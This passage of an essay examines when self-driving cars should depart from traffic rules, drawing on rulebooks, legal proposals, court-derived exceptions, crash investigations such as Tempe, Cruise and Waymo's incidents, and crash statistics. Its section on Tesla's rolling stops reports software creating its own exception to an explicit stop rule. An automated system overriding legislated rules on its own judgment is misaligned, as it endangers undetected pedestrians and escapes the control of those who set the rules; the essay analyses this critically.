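RSS doesn't settle what a car should do when a traffic rule conflicts with safety, as when it can give a cyclist enough room only by crossing a solid line. The rulebooks that Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019 can handle such conflicts because they measure how badly a path breaks each rule and rank some rules above others. A path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better.

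Suppose that the highest rule is to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room. Below it are two rules with no ranking between them, one against crossing the solid line and one against speeding. Three ways of passing the cyclist might score as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Rule | Squeeze past | Cross the line slowly | Cross the line fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for cyclist (centimetres short) | 70 | 0 | 0 |
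| Solid line (metres driven beyond it) | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Speed limit (km/h over) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Crossing the solid line slowly beats squeezing past the cyclist, because it does worse on the solid-line rule but better on the rule about cyclists, which ranks higher. Neither crossing slowly nor crossing fast beats the other, because each does worse on a rule without doing better on a higher-ranked one. The planner needs another criterion, such as comfort, to choose between them, unless the designer ranks one of the two rules above the other. Being able to leave rules unranked is useful because a company can write down only the rankings it is sure of, and a regulator can add the rest without rewriting the rules.

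Where the designer does rank one rule above another, however, any breach of the higher rule outweighs any breach of the lower one, regardless of size. Suppose one path leaves the cyclist 1.49 metres and stays in its lane, while another leaves the full 1.5 metres but runs for 200 metres on the wrong side of the road. The ranking favours the second path because the first breaks the higher rule by one centimetre. The car has enough information to identify this choice as absurd, but the ranking prevents it from using that information.

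The designer could tell the planner to ignore shortfalls of less than 10 centimetres, but then a 9-centimetre shortfall would have no effect while an 11-centimetre one would outweigh every lower-ranked rule. Merging the two rules into a single weighted score would bring back the soft penalties that rankings were meant to replace. Adding probabilities, as the risk-aware rulebooks of 2026 do, would not fix the problem by itself, because a strict ranking of risks can still keep a car from leaving its driveway.

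### The dispute over lawful rule-breaking

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, asked the public whether self-driving cars should ever break traffic rules. *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), an article in the technology law journal MTLR, describes the three situations the commission asked about: mounting the kerb, exceeding the speed limit, and edging through pedestrians in the way. The commission was gathering material for a "digital highway code" that machines could read.

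For speeding, one option was to copy the tolerance that British police already apply, which is 10% of the limit plus 2 mph. A car could then do 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph on a 70 mph motorway. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) reviewed the published replies from the 178 respondents. Some respondents opposed any tolerance, arguing that limits reflect the physics of a crash and that the tolerance would become the new limit. They thought the police margin exists because old speedometers were inaccurate and people's attention lapses, and that neither reason applies to a computer.

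Supporters of some flexibility argued that differences in speed are dangerous. A car that keeps to 30 while everyone else does 35 may provoke frustrated drivers to overtake where they shouldn't. Others wanted an exception for a car that has begun to overtake and needs to finish before it meets oncoming traffic, perhaps with a limit of 5 or 10 seconds. Opponents replied that a manoeuvre which needs excess speed should never have begun, or that the driver should abandon it. This is a good argument against planning to speed, but it is weaker when the overtaking was safe at the start and the driver being overtaken then accelerated, because dropping back may no longer be possible.

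Respondents also disagreed about when a self-driving car should be allowed to mount the pavement. Most would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle past. Only about a third would accept it as a way to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it, because children, older people and people with impaired sight or hearing may be unable to get out of the way. Even supporters worried about bursting a tyre or losing control at speed. The trade body for British carmakers suggested redesigning roads so that cars seldom need to mount the pavement, and allowing it as a last resort until then.

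These replies are opinions about what would be safe, and few rest on measurements. Reed and colleagues do cite Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely to be struck from behind as vehicles with human drivers. Goodall suggested that the way automated vehicles stop and stay stopped at junctions probably contributed. That fits the idea that rigid driving surprises people, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell how many of those stops the law required.

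The dispute matters more for machines because traffic rules are strict but people enforce them leniently against human drivers. A person who drifts up to 32 in a 30 zone on an empty road will almost certainly face no penalty. A self-driving car records its speed, so every small breach leaves evidence. A legislature that wants self-driving cars to drive as people do would have to write some of that leniency into the law.

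According to Reed and colleagues, Recommendation 4 of a 2020 report by experts advising the European Commission called for careful consideration of when automated vehicles might be allowed not to comply with traffic rules. Another recommendation said that these vehicles should, at a minimum, cause no more physical harm than ordinary driving does. The experts didn't list which breaches should be permitted.

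Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone could supply one. They instead propose "ethical goal functions", formulas that score a car's possible actions by what society values, with safety first. Governments would set the formulas after public consultation, test them in simulation and revise them as evidence came in. To decide whether to exceed a speed limit, a car would calculate which speed scored highest given the weather, the road and the people nearby. Every manufacturer in a country would have to use the same formula, but could still compete on comfort or a sporty ride. Reed and colleagues oppose letting owners choose their own ethical settings, since an owner who favoured passengers might cause a pedestrian's death.

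They are right that a legislature has a better claim than a carmaker to decide how much risk cyclists should bear. But they don't give an example of a goal function, and acknowledge that nobody had yet provided one. They also reject fixed lists because no one can foresee every situation, but someone has to set a goal function's weights in advance too. A member of parliament who understands "cars may mount the pavement at walking pace to let an ambulance through" may not be able to tell what changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.4 will do.

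### Exceptions taken from the courts

Chris Gerdes, one of the engineers who had ranked collisions in the style of Asimov, later worked with engineers at Ford on a different approach. According to Stanford HAI, the project began with the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law applied to automated driving. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argue that it can apply, because the law includes judges' decisions as well as the traffic code. Judges have spent decades deciding when drivers may depart from the code, and developers can take the exceptions from those rulings.

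The main source of exceptions to traffic law is the necessity defence, which excuses someone who broke a law to prevent something worse. Florida's jury instructions require a real and imminent danger that the defendant did not intentionally cause. The defendant must also have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that citizens need not bleed to death to obey the Vehicle Code.

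A Texas court held that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane, if doing so is prudent. The ruling covers much of Goodall's fallen-branch case. But some courts have insisted on a rule's exact wording. In Florida, parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop.

D'Amato and colleagues reduce this material to four principles:

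- The car must keep its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to help another.
- It may set aside a traffic rule when that is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, provided that obeying would do more harm and nobody else's safety suffers.
- In all other cases it must obey explicit rules.
- Where a rule calls for judgment, it may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving, if the risk is reasonable.

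A car stuck behind a double-parked van can therefore cross the centre line where the law allows drivers to pass an "obstruction", since a developer can reasonably count the van as one. Where the law makes no such exception, the car has to wait, however many people are queuing. D'Amato and colleagues advise developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with the regulator. They see an advantage in this, because these cars would follow a speed limit changed by the legislature, whereas human drivers may ignore it. Schauer similarly argued that correcting bad rules should be left to the people with authority to change them.

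The principles are easier to check than a goal function, and they would have avoided many of the silly results that critics attribute to strict rules. But they are strict about collisions. D'Amato and colleagues treat any collision as a harm, whatever its severity, and forbid the car to cause one to prevent another. If a child runs into the road and the car can miss her only by scraping the side of an occupied car in the next lane, the 2022 principles require the car to brake in its lane, even if it will hit the child. Gerdes and Thornton's earlier ranking would have allowed the scrape.

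That rule ignores the severity of the harm, which matters greatly here. The case for it is partly moral, because the people in the next lane have done nothing to put themselves at risk, and partly practical. D'Amato and colleagues doubt that a car can accurately predict the outcome of a crash several seconds ahead, so an apparently minor scrape may push the other car into oncoming traffic. That uncertainty is a fair reason to require strong evidence before the car swerves into anyone, but it doesn't justify ignoring severity when the choice is clearly between denting a door and killing a child.

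Deciding whether to excuse a person is also different from instructing a machine. Courts judge emergencies afterwards, with all the circumstances before them, and Germany's ethics commission warned that programmers cannot readily turn those verdicts into general rules made in advance. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an article in the *German Law Journal*, treats the programming of cars as a separate question for the legislature, because lawyers in the old criminal cases were asking whether to punish somebody for a split-second choice. The objection to deriving rules from verdicts has little force when a car crosses an empty lane to miss a cyclist, because nobody would want it to do anything else. It has much more force when someone will be hurt either way, and in those cases D'Amato and colleagues refuse to trade one person's safety for another's.

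Court decisions are also an uneven source. They are binding only in the state where they were made, and very few traffic offences reach an appeal court. A developer will find many decisions on rear-end collisions but perhaps none on edging through a crowd.

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) proposes a framework that draws on interviews with experts. The framework puts safety first but allows limited departures from the law when strict obedience would undermine "key values". That could free the car behind the van without a regulator having to act. But somebody must decide which values are key and how much inconvenience is enough to undermine them.

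### What UN, German and British rules allow

UN Regulation 157 sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane while a person stays ready to take over. It requires these systems to obey the traffic rules of the country they are in. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, lists the three conditions that must be met for the car to swerve to avoid a crash. Swerving must be at least as safe for the occupants and everyone else as braking, it must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and it must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

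Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in an emergency. A car that swerves has to predict how several other people will react, while a car that brakes in its lane adds fewer uncertainties. This is a sensible default and can be stated in a short rule, but making it absolute would be too strict, because it would forbid a car to steer round a child even when the next lane was empty. The UN conditions avoid this by allowing a car to swerve when it can establish that doing so is safe. They leave national law to decide who pays for a mistake.

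In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow cars with no driver in approved areas. These cars must obey traffic rules and have a system for avoiding accidents. According to Hölzer's summary, the system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm, must put human life first when it has to choose between kinds of harm, and must not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age. A 2022 decree adds that the car may not put its occupants' safety above that of other road users. Neither text settles whether a car should hit one person to save several, and *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* criticises this omission.

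Under the Act, if a driverless car can continue only by breaking traffic law, as with the parked van, it must first enter a minimal risk condition. This is the stable stopped state it is designed to reach when it should not go on. The car then proposes a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who monitors it remotely. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre if the car's data give a clear enough picture and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.

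This arrangement combines a strict rule with a human supervisor who sees only the cases the rule handles badly. It prevents the car from making its own exceptions and makes a named person answerable for each one. Consulting the supervisor takes time, so the arrangement can help with a van in the road but not with a child, and it fails if the car loses its data connection. The vehicle's registered keeper must carry insurance and is liable to people injured in an accident, regardless of fault. The supervisor can be liable for careless decisions, and the manufacturer for defects.

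To be approved under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without human control. The Act defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it does not require perfect obedience. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles to guide approval decisions. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025, when it also said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

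Under the Act, someone sitting behind the wheel while the car drives itself is immune from prosecution for how it drives. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator, which can fine it, order it to change the software, or suspend the authorisation. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates injured people first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

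The British approach judges a car by its whole record, so a company need not lose its licence over one justified trip onto the pavement. But under an "acceptably low" rate of infractions, a breach that saved a life counts the same as one caused by a bug, unless the safety principles or the regulator distinguish between them. The Act does not list excuses for cars, but the principles could settle situations such as the three that the Law Commission raised in 2018.

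## What driverless cars did on the road, 2018–2026

Reports on real crashes are the best test so far of the claim that strict rules ignore context. Unlike a writer inventing a thought experiment, investigators have to work out what the car detected from recorded data, and they can often establish which rule the software was applying and what information it had.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at close to the 45 mph speed limit. The operator at the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

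The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. To predict where she would go, the software followed these rules:

- Classify each object, then predict its path from its past positions and from the usual goal of that kind of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally continue along it.
- Give no goal to a pedestrian who is not near a crosswalk.
- Treat an unknown object as stationary.
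- If an object's classification changes, ignore its past positions.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it kept changing its classification:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
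| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking steadily across the road the whole time. Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using the positions it had already measured.

The rule about past positions did at least as much harm as the one about crosswalks, though people often treat the crosswalk rule as the whole explanation. NTSB writes that the design did not include "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but the same report says that the software could use a person's speed to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

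Based on the speeds in the timeline, the car was about 50 metres from the woman when the software first classified her as a bicycle. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and had restricted how abruptly it could build up, but even within those limits the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. By the time the software identified the danger, the car was about 22 metres away and could not stop in time.

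Another rule then took effect. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and she had a chance to take over. If a collision was still unavoidable, the software then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. Uber said it was worried that false detections would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. But if the car had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the woman at about 17 mph instead of 39.

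The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

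The Tempe crash satisfies all five steps of the context claim. The software's rules ignored the woman's movement across the road, although it mattered and the car had measured it. The car behaved as its designers had specified, and she died. The crash is also a clear case of badly drafted rules. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and the city had put up four signs telling pedestrians not to cross there, so it evidently expected some to try. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber changed the software with two short rules, one to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes and the other to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

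### Pulling over with a woman under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. After a side impact, the taxi left the traffic lane by default, which is often sensible because a stationary car can cause another crash. But in this case the woman was under the car. One of its cameras had recorded her legs, though the software did not keep track of them.

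This was mainly a failure of perception, since the taxi applied a reasonable rule to the wrong facts. But the rule was also badly written, because it let the car move off based on an uncertain classification. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. A stricter, cruder rule that kept the car still after any collision until a person had checked would have prevented the dragging. That rule would use less context, and cars following it would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump.

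### Dark traffic lights

A power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. California law requires drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, said its cars could follow that rule. But some stalled at junctions while they waited for a person to confirm what to do, according to SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026).

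Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for confirmation to remote assistance staff, who can respond to a car's queries or suggest a path but don't steer it. The outage produced so many requests at once that responses came late. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

If the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive, 1,000 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next one will wait 10 minutes for an answer. A waiting car can also block cars that don't need help.

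The rule was badly written, because asking a human to check works for a single broken light but fails when thousands go out together. Waymo could quickly learn how large the outage was, though a car at one junction might not have known. The cars would have kept moving if they had treated each dark light as a stop sign, but that might have been riskier where other drivers weren't taking turns. The delay came from asking for human judgment, not from obeying traffic law too strictly.

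### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus in Austin was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

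*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, says that the passing traffic prompted the question, whereas the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the story is right, other drivers' illegal passing reduced the software's confidence in a correct conclusion.

The rule was sound, and the car obeyed it until the agent answered. If the software had been required to keep the car stopped for as long as the signals might be active, the agent's mistake would have done no harm, so the case counts against discretion more than against the rule. A defender of discretion could fairly call the mistake a failure of perception, because Waymo had asked the agent about a fact, not whether to make an exception. But Waymo had also decided that one person's answer was enough to release the car while the stop arms were out.

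Waiting longer would usually have delayed the car by a minute or two. To keep the car from getting stuck behind a broken-down bus, the software could let it move once two agents had said "no", but keep it stopped if either said "yes". If each agent wrongly said "no" once in 50 cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so once in 2,500. In practice they would be looking at the same pictures, so their mistakes would often coincide.

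Five human drivers also passed the bus, but Waymo's problem went beyond one bad answer. The Star reports that the company had recalled its software in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another on 25 March. These cases are poor evidence that strict obedience is dangerous, because the cars broke the law. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* recounts that the school district had asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. A ban covering those hours would have been very over-inclusive, but it would have prevented the illegal passes.

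The most plausible recent case of a car ignoring context happened in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. A pupil got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The Waymo car could have detected the queue, and its map could show a school nearby, which were both reasons to expect children. With a half-second response and firm braking, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 from 10 mph. The NTSB has yet to establish a cause, or whether a careful human driver would have been going more slowly.

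### Ambulances, police tape and geofences

A Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. The ambulance had to take another route, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, and firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars blocking nearby streets. Waymo told CBS News, in *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that an officer had helped. CBS News reports that the video shows the car inching forward without clearing the road, and the officer then getting in and driving it away. Both accounts could be true, because the car could have begun its turn immediately and still been in the way.

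The city's ambulance chief said that crews had reached the shooting within 57 seconds and that he did not think the blockage affected any patient, so the case shows a risk more than a harm. It isn't clear which rule, if any, kept the car there. Drivers normally pull over and stop for an ambulance, but on a narrow street stopping can block it, so two sound rules, to stop for an ambulance and to keep its path clear, may have conflicted. The car may also have been turning as fast as it safely could.

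On 8 July, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers about what it called a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not "rare or extreme 'edge cases'". It said it would arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear developers' solutions, and threatened enforcement against those that did not fix serious problems.

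The letter names no company and gives no number of incidents, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. Its argument about foresight is stronger. Every city has fires, so a defender of rules can't excuse a drafter who failed to provide for them the way they could excuse one who missed a freak event. In November 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive had called an illegal pass of a school bus an "edge case", as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, though school buses are as easy to foresee as fires. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the announcement that accompanied the letter, says the agency has begun work on national performance standards for automated vehicles.

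Since 1 July, California has required driverless car companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, SFist reports. Officials can also issue an "emergency geofencing directive", which gives a company two minutes to clear its cars from a marked area. This is a strict rule that brings in context from outside the car. The fire chief knows about the fire, so the car only has to compare its position with a boundary on a map, without recognising smoke or tape. However, the directive can't help until an official issues it, and the first ambulance may arrive before then.

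Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must report the details within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can limit their fleets or suspend their permits. Previously officers had nobody to cite, so police in San Bruno who saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn could only notify the company. Geo News' *California will 'ticket' self-driving cars* (2026) describes the new notices as fines, but SFist and Centrum.cz say they are not. From 2028, a separate law will allow penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

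Companies and reporters can also disagree about what a car did. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that on 20 November a Waymo car drove through tape around a crash scene and got stuck. Waymo said that an officer had strung the tape while the car was stationary, and that the tape later came loose and fell in front of it. By Waymo's account, the car then inched forward and stopped when the officer signalled. If Waymo is right, the car may have treated the road as open again once the tape fell. A person might also have thought the road was open, but probably not with a police officer standing there.

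### Cones on the freeway

Waymo's problems with freeway roadworks are the clearest official evidence of rules in conflict. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) said his car had "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". Waymo replied that its vehicles safely passed more than 10,000 construction zones a day.

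In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a failure to settle a conflict between two sound rules, avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes, and the second would be a failure of perception. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software gave construction zones more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

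A strict ban on crossing a line of cones would have kept the cars out. But a car might need to cross the line to avoid a lorry swerving into its lane, so the ban would need an exception for imminent collisions, like the one D'Amato and colleagues took from the courts.

The changes were not enough. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass two police cars that were weaving across Interstate 280 to slow the traffic behind them, and the police had to move across to block it. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* explains that such "traffic breaks" are common in California and that this one protected workers standing on the freeway ahead.

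Overtaking a slower car on the left is normally legal, but here the reason the police were weaving mattered, and lane markings and speed limits don't convey that. Investigators have not published whether the software recognised the police cars, so it isn't clear whether it misread the scene or had no rule for it. If it had no rule, the rules were badly drafted, because any developer working in California could have learned about traffic breaks.

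California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) but continued tests with trained staff at the wheel. Waymo said the encounters on Highway 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. The California ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

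The ban is an over-inclusive rule, since it covers every mile of freeway to keep cars out of a few construction zones. Freeways usually have fewer serious crashes per mile than city streets, so diverting taxis onto those streets also carries a risk. But the regulator had already let Waymo resume after one attempted repair, and workers on foot have little protection if another repair fails.

In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says the data show that automated cars are safer than human drivers. But he adds that such a car often "can't understand context". That comment fits the traffic break well but the construction zones less well, because ordinary traffic rules cover cones and closure signs.

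### The incidents compared

| Event | Rule or default | Fact that mattered | Did the system have it? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Ignore past positions after reclassifying; delay emergency braking | Someone was walking across the road | Yes, but it stopped using it | Badly written rules |
| Cruise, 2023 | Pull over after a side impact | A woman was under the car | Only as camera images | Misread facts, plus a badly written rule |
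| Power cut, 2025 | Treat a dark light as a stop sign, but sometimes ask first | Thousands of lights were out | The company did; each car may not have | Badly written rule about asking |
| Austin school bus, January 2026 | Stay stopped while the signals are active | The signals were active | It was unsure, and the agent's answer was wrong | Misread facts, so the car broke the rule |
| Austin ambulance, March 2026 | Not established | An ambulance needed the road | Probably | Possibly a conflict of rules |
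| Freeway construction, May 2026 | Avoid hazards; stay out of closed lanes | The lane was closed | In some cases, perhaps not all | Conflict of rules, misread facts or both |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Not established | Police were holding traffic back | Not established | Misread facts or a missing rule |

Tempe is the only case in the table that clearly fits every step of the context claim. Most of the others involve a car that misread the scene or broke the rule that would have kept people safe. Waymo's recalls are similar, in that none concerned a car that obeyed a traffic law too strictly. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six up to the summer of 2026, for collisions with gates, chains and utility poles, and for trouble with towed vehicles, school buses, flooded roads and construction zones.

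This record is somewhat biased toward dangerous failures. Recalls address safety defects, and waiting too long behind a van is less likely to count as one than hitting a pole. Investigators also have little reason to reconstruct a delay in which nobody was hurt. The cases can show that strict obedience is not the main cause of the failures regulators have acted on, but they can't show how often it causes smaller problems.

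### A car designed to roll through stop signs

Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a driver must supervise, once let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, the kind of exception that critics of strict rules might want. It did so only when the driver had enabled the feature, the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was adequate, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

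Many human drivers do the same, and the exception accounted for much of the relevant context. At 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second can stop in less than 2 metres. But NHTSA objected that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles to disable the feature. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

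The recall therefore isn't evidence that rolling through stop signs had hurt anyone, but it shows a weakness in letting software decide when a rule is unnecessary. The exception depended on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop is useful partly because it gives a driver more time to notice somebody missed at first. The car would be most likely to use the exception wrongly when it had failed to detect a pedestrian, which is also when that pedestrian most needs it to stop.

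Tesla had also, in effect, added an exception that legislatures had not written into the law. D'Amato and colleagues would have required the car to stop, because no collision was imminent and the rule is explicit.

### Crash rates and what they leave out

Researchers compare crash rates per mile to find out whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall, which none of these incidents shows. Waymo says its vehicles have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to Centrum.cz.

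The Waymo figure comes from the company itself, so the institute's is more independent. The two can't be compared directly, though, because they cover different crashes. Waymo's includes only those with serious consequences, while a general crash rate includes minor bumps, many of which the driverless car could not have prevented. A fair comparison also has to use human crashes on similar roads, since a taxi that stays in a city faces different dangers from a car on a rural highway.

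Rear-end crashes were an early exception to the good record. In 2021, Goodall found that automated cars of an earlier generation were 4.8 times as likely to be struck from behind. Uber's test fleet had a similar pattern. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the one in Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car.

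More recent figures are better. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, and no statistically significant increase in any of 11 types of crash, including front-to-rear collisions. This does not fully resolve Goodall's point, because the front-to-rear category includes both hitting another car and being hit. Driverless cars could be struck from behind unusually often without raising the total if they almost never hit the car ahead.

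Crash rates are evidence against the broad claim that a machine following fixed procedures must be more dangerous than a person who can respond to context. Human drivers can respond to context, but some are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If the operator in Tempe had been watching the road, she could have saved the woman. If the 68% figure is roughly right, replacing human drivers with these cars on the same streets would prevent many crashes, even though the cars sometimes do things that no sensible driver would.

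But a crash rate includes only crashes. It leaves out an illegal pass of a school bus if no child steps out, and a drive through roadworks if the workers jump clear, so such incidents appear in the rate only when somebody gets hurt. If cars passed 20 stopped buses and hit nobody, the chance of hitting a child on each pass could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

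Driverless cars can also cause harm that crash statistics don't count, such as by blocking ambulances. If human drivers had 20 serious-injury crashes in 100 million miles and driverless cars had one, the reduction would be 95%. If blocked ambulances led to one more serious injury over the same distance, the real reduction would be 90%, but the crash figure would still be 95%. The cars in this example would still be far safer than human drivers.

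Counting incidents without counting miles has the opposite weakness. Scripps News reports that a CNN analysis in June found hundreds of cases in which driverless taxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle instinctively. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of its rides were uneventful, which can also be true. The recall report lists 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones between 11 April and 18 May. At 10,000 zones a day, Waymo's cars would have passed about 380,000 in that time, which works out to one known failure per 29,000 zones. But many of those zones were presumably on city streets, so the failure rate on freeways was probably higher.

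The averages also do not show whether strict rules helped or hurt. Waymo's cars rely heavily on machine learning, so their record does not test a purely rule-based driver, and they differ from human drivers in eyesight, reaction time and sobriety as well as in the rules they follow. A better test would compare two versions of the same software on the same recorded drives, one that always stays behind a stopped school bus and one that can leave when a remote agent says so. The company would need to count illegal passes, near misses and delays as well as collisions.

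## Written rules interpreted by language models, 2022–2026

A programmer who wanted a car to respect funeral processions once had to define a funeral procession in code. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue any text they are given, have made this less necessary. An engineer can give a model a rule in ordinary words and a description of a scene, and ask whether the rule applies. This removes an obstacle that roboticists described in 2009. They said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English", as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

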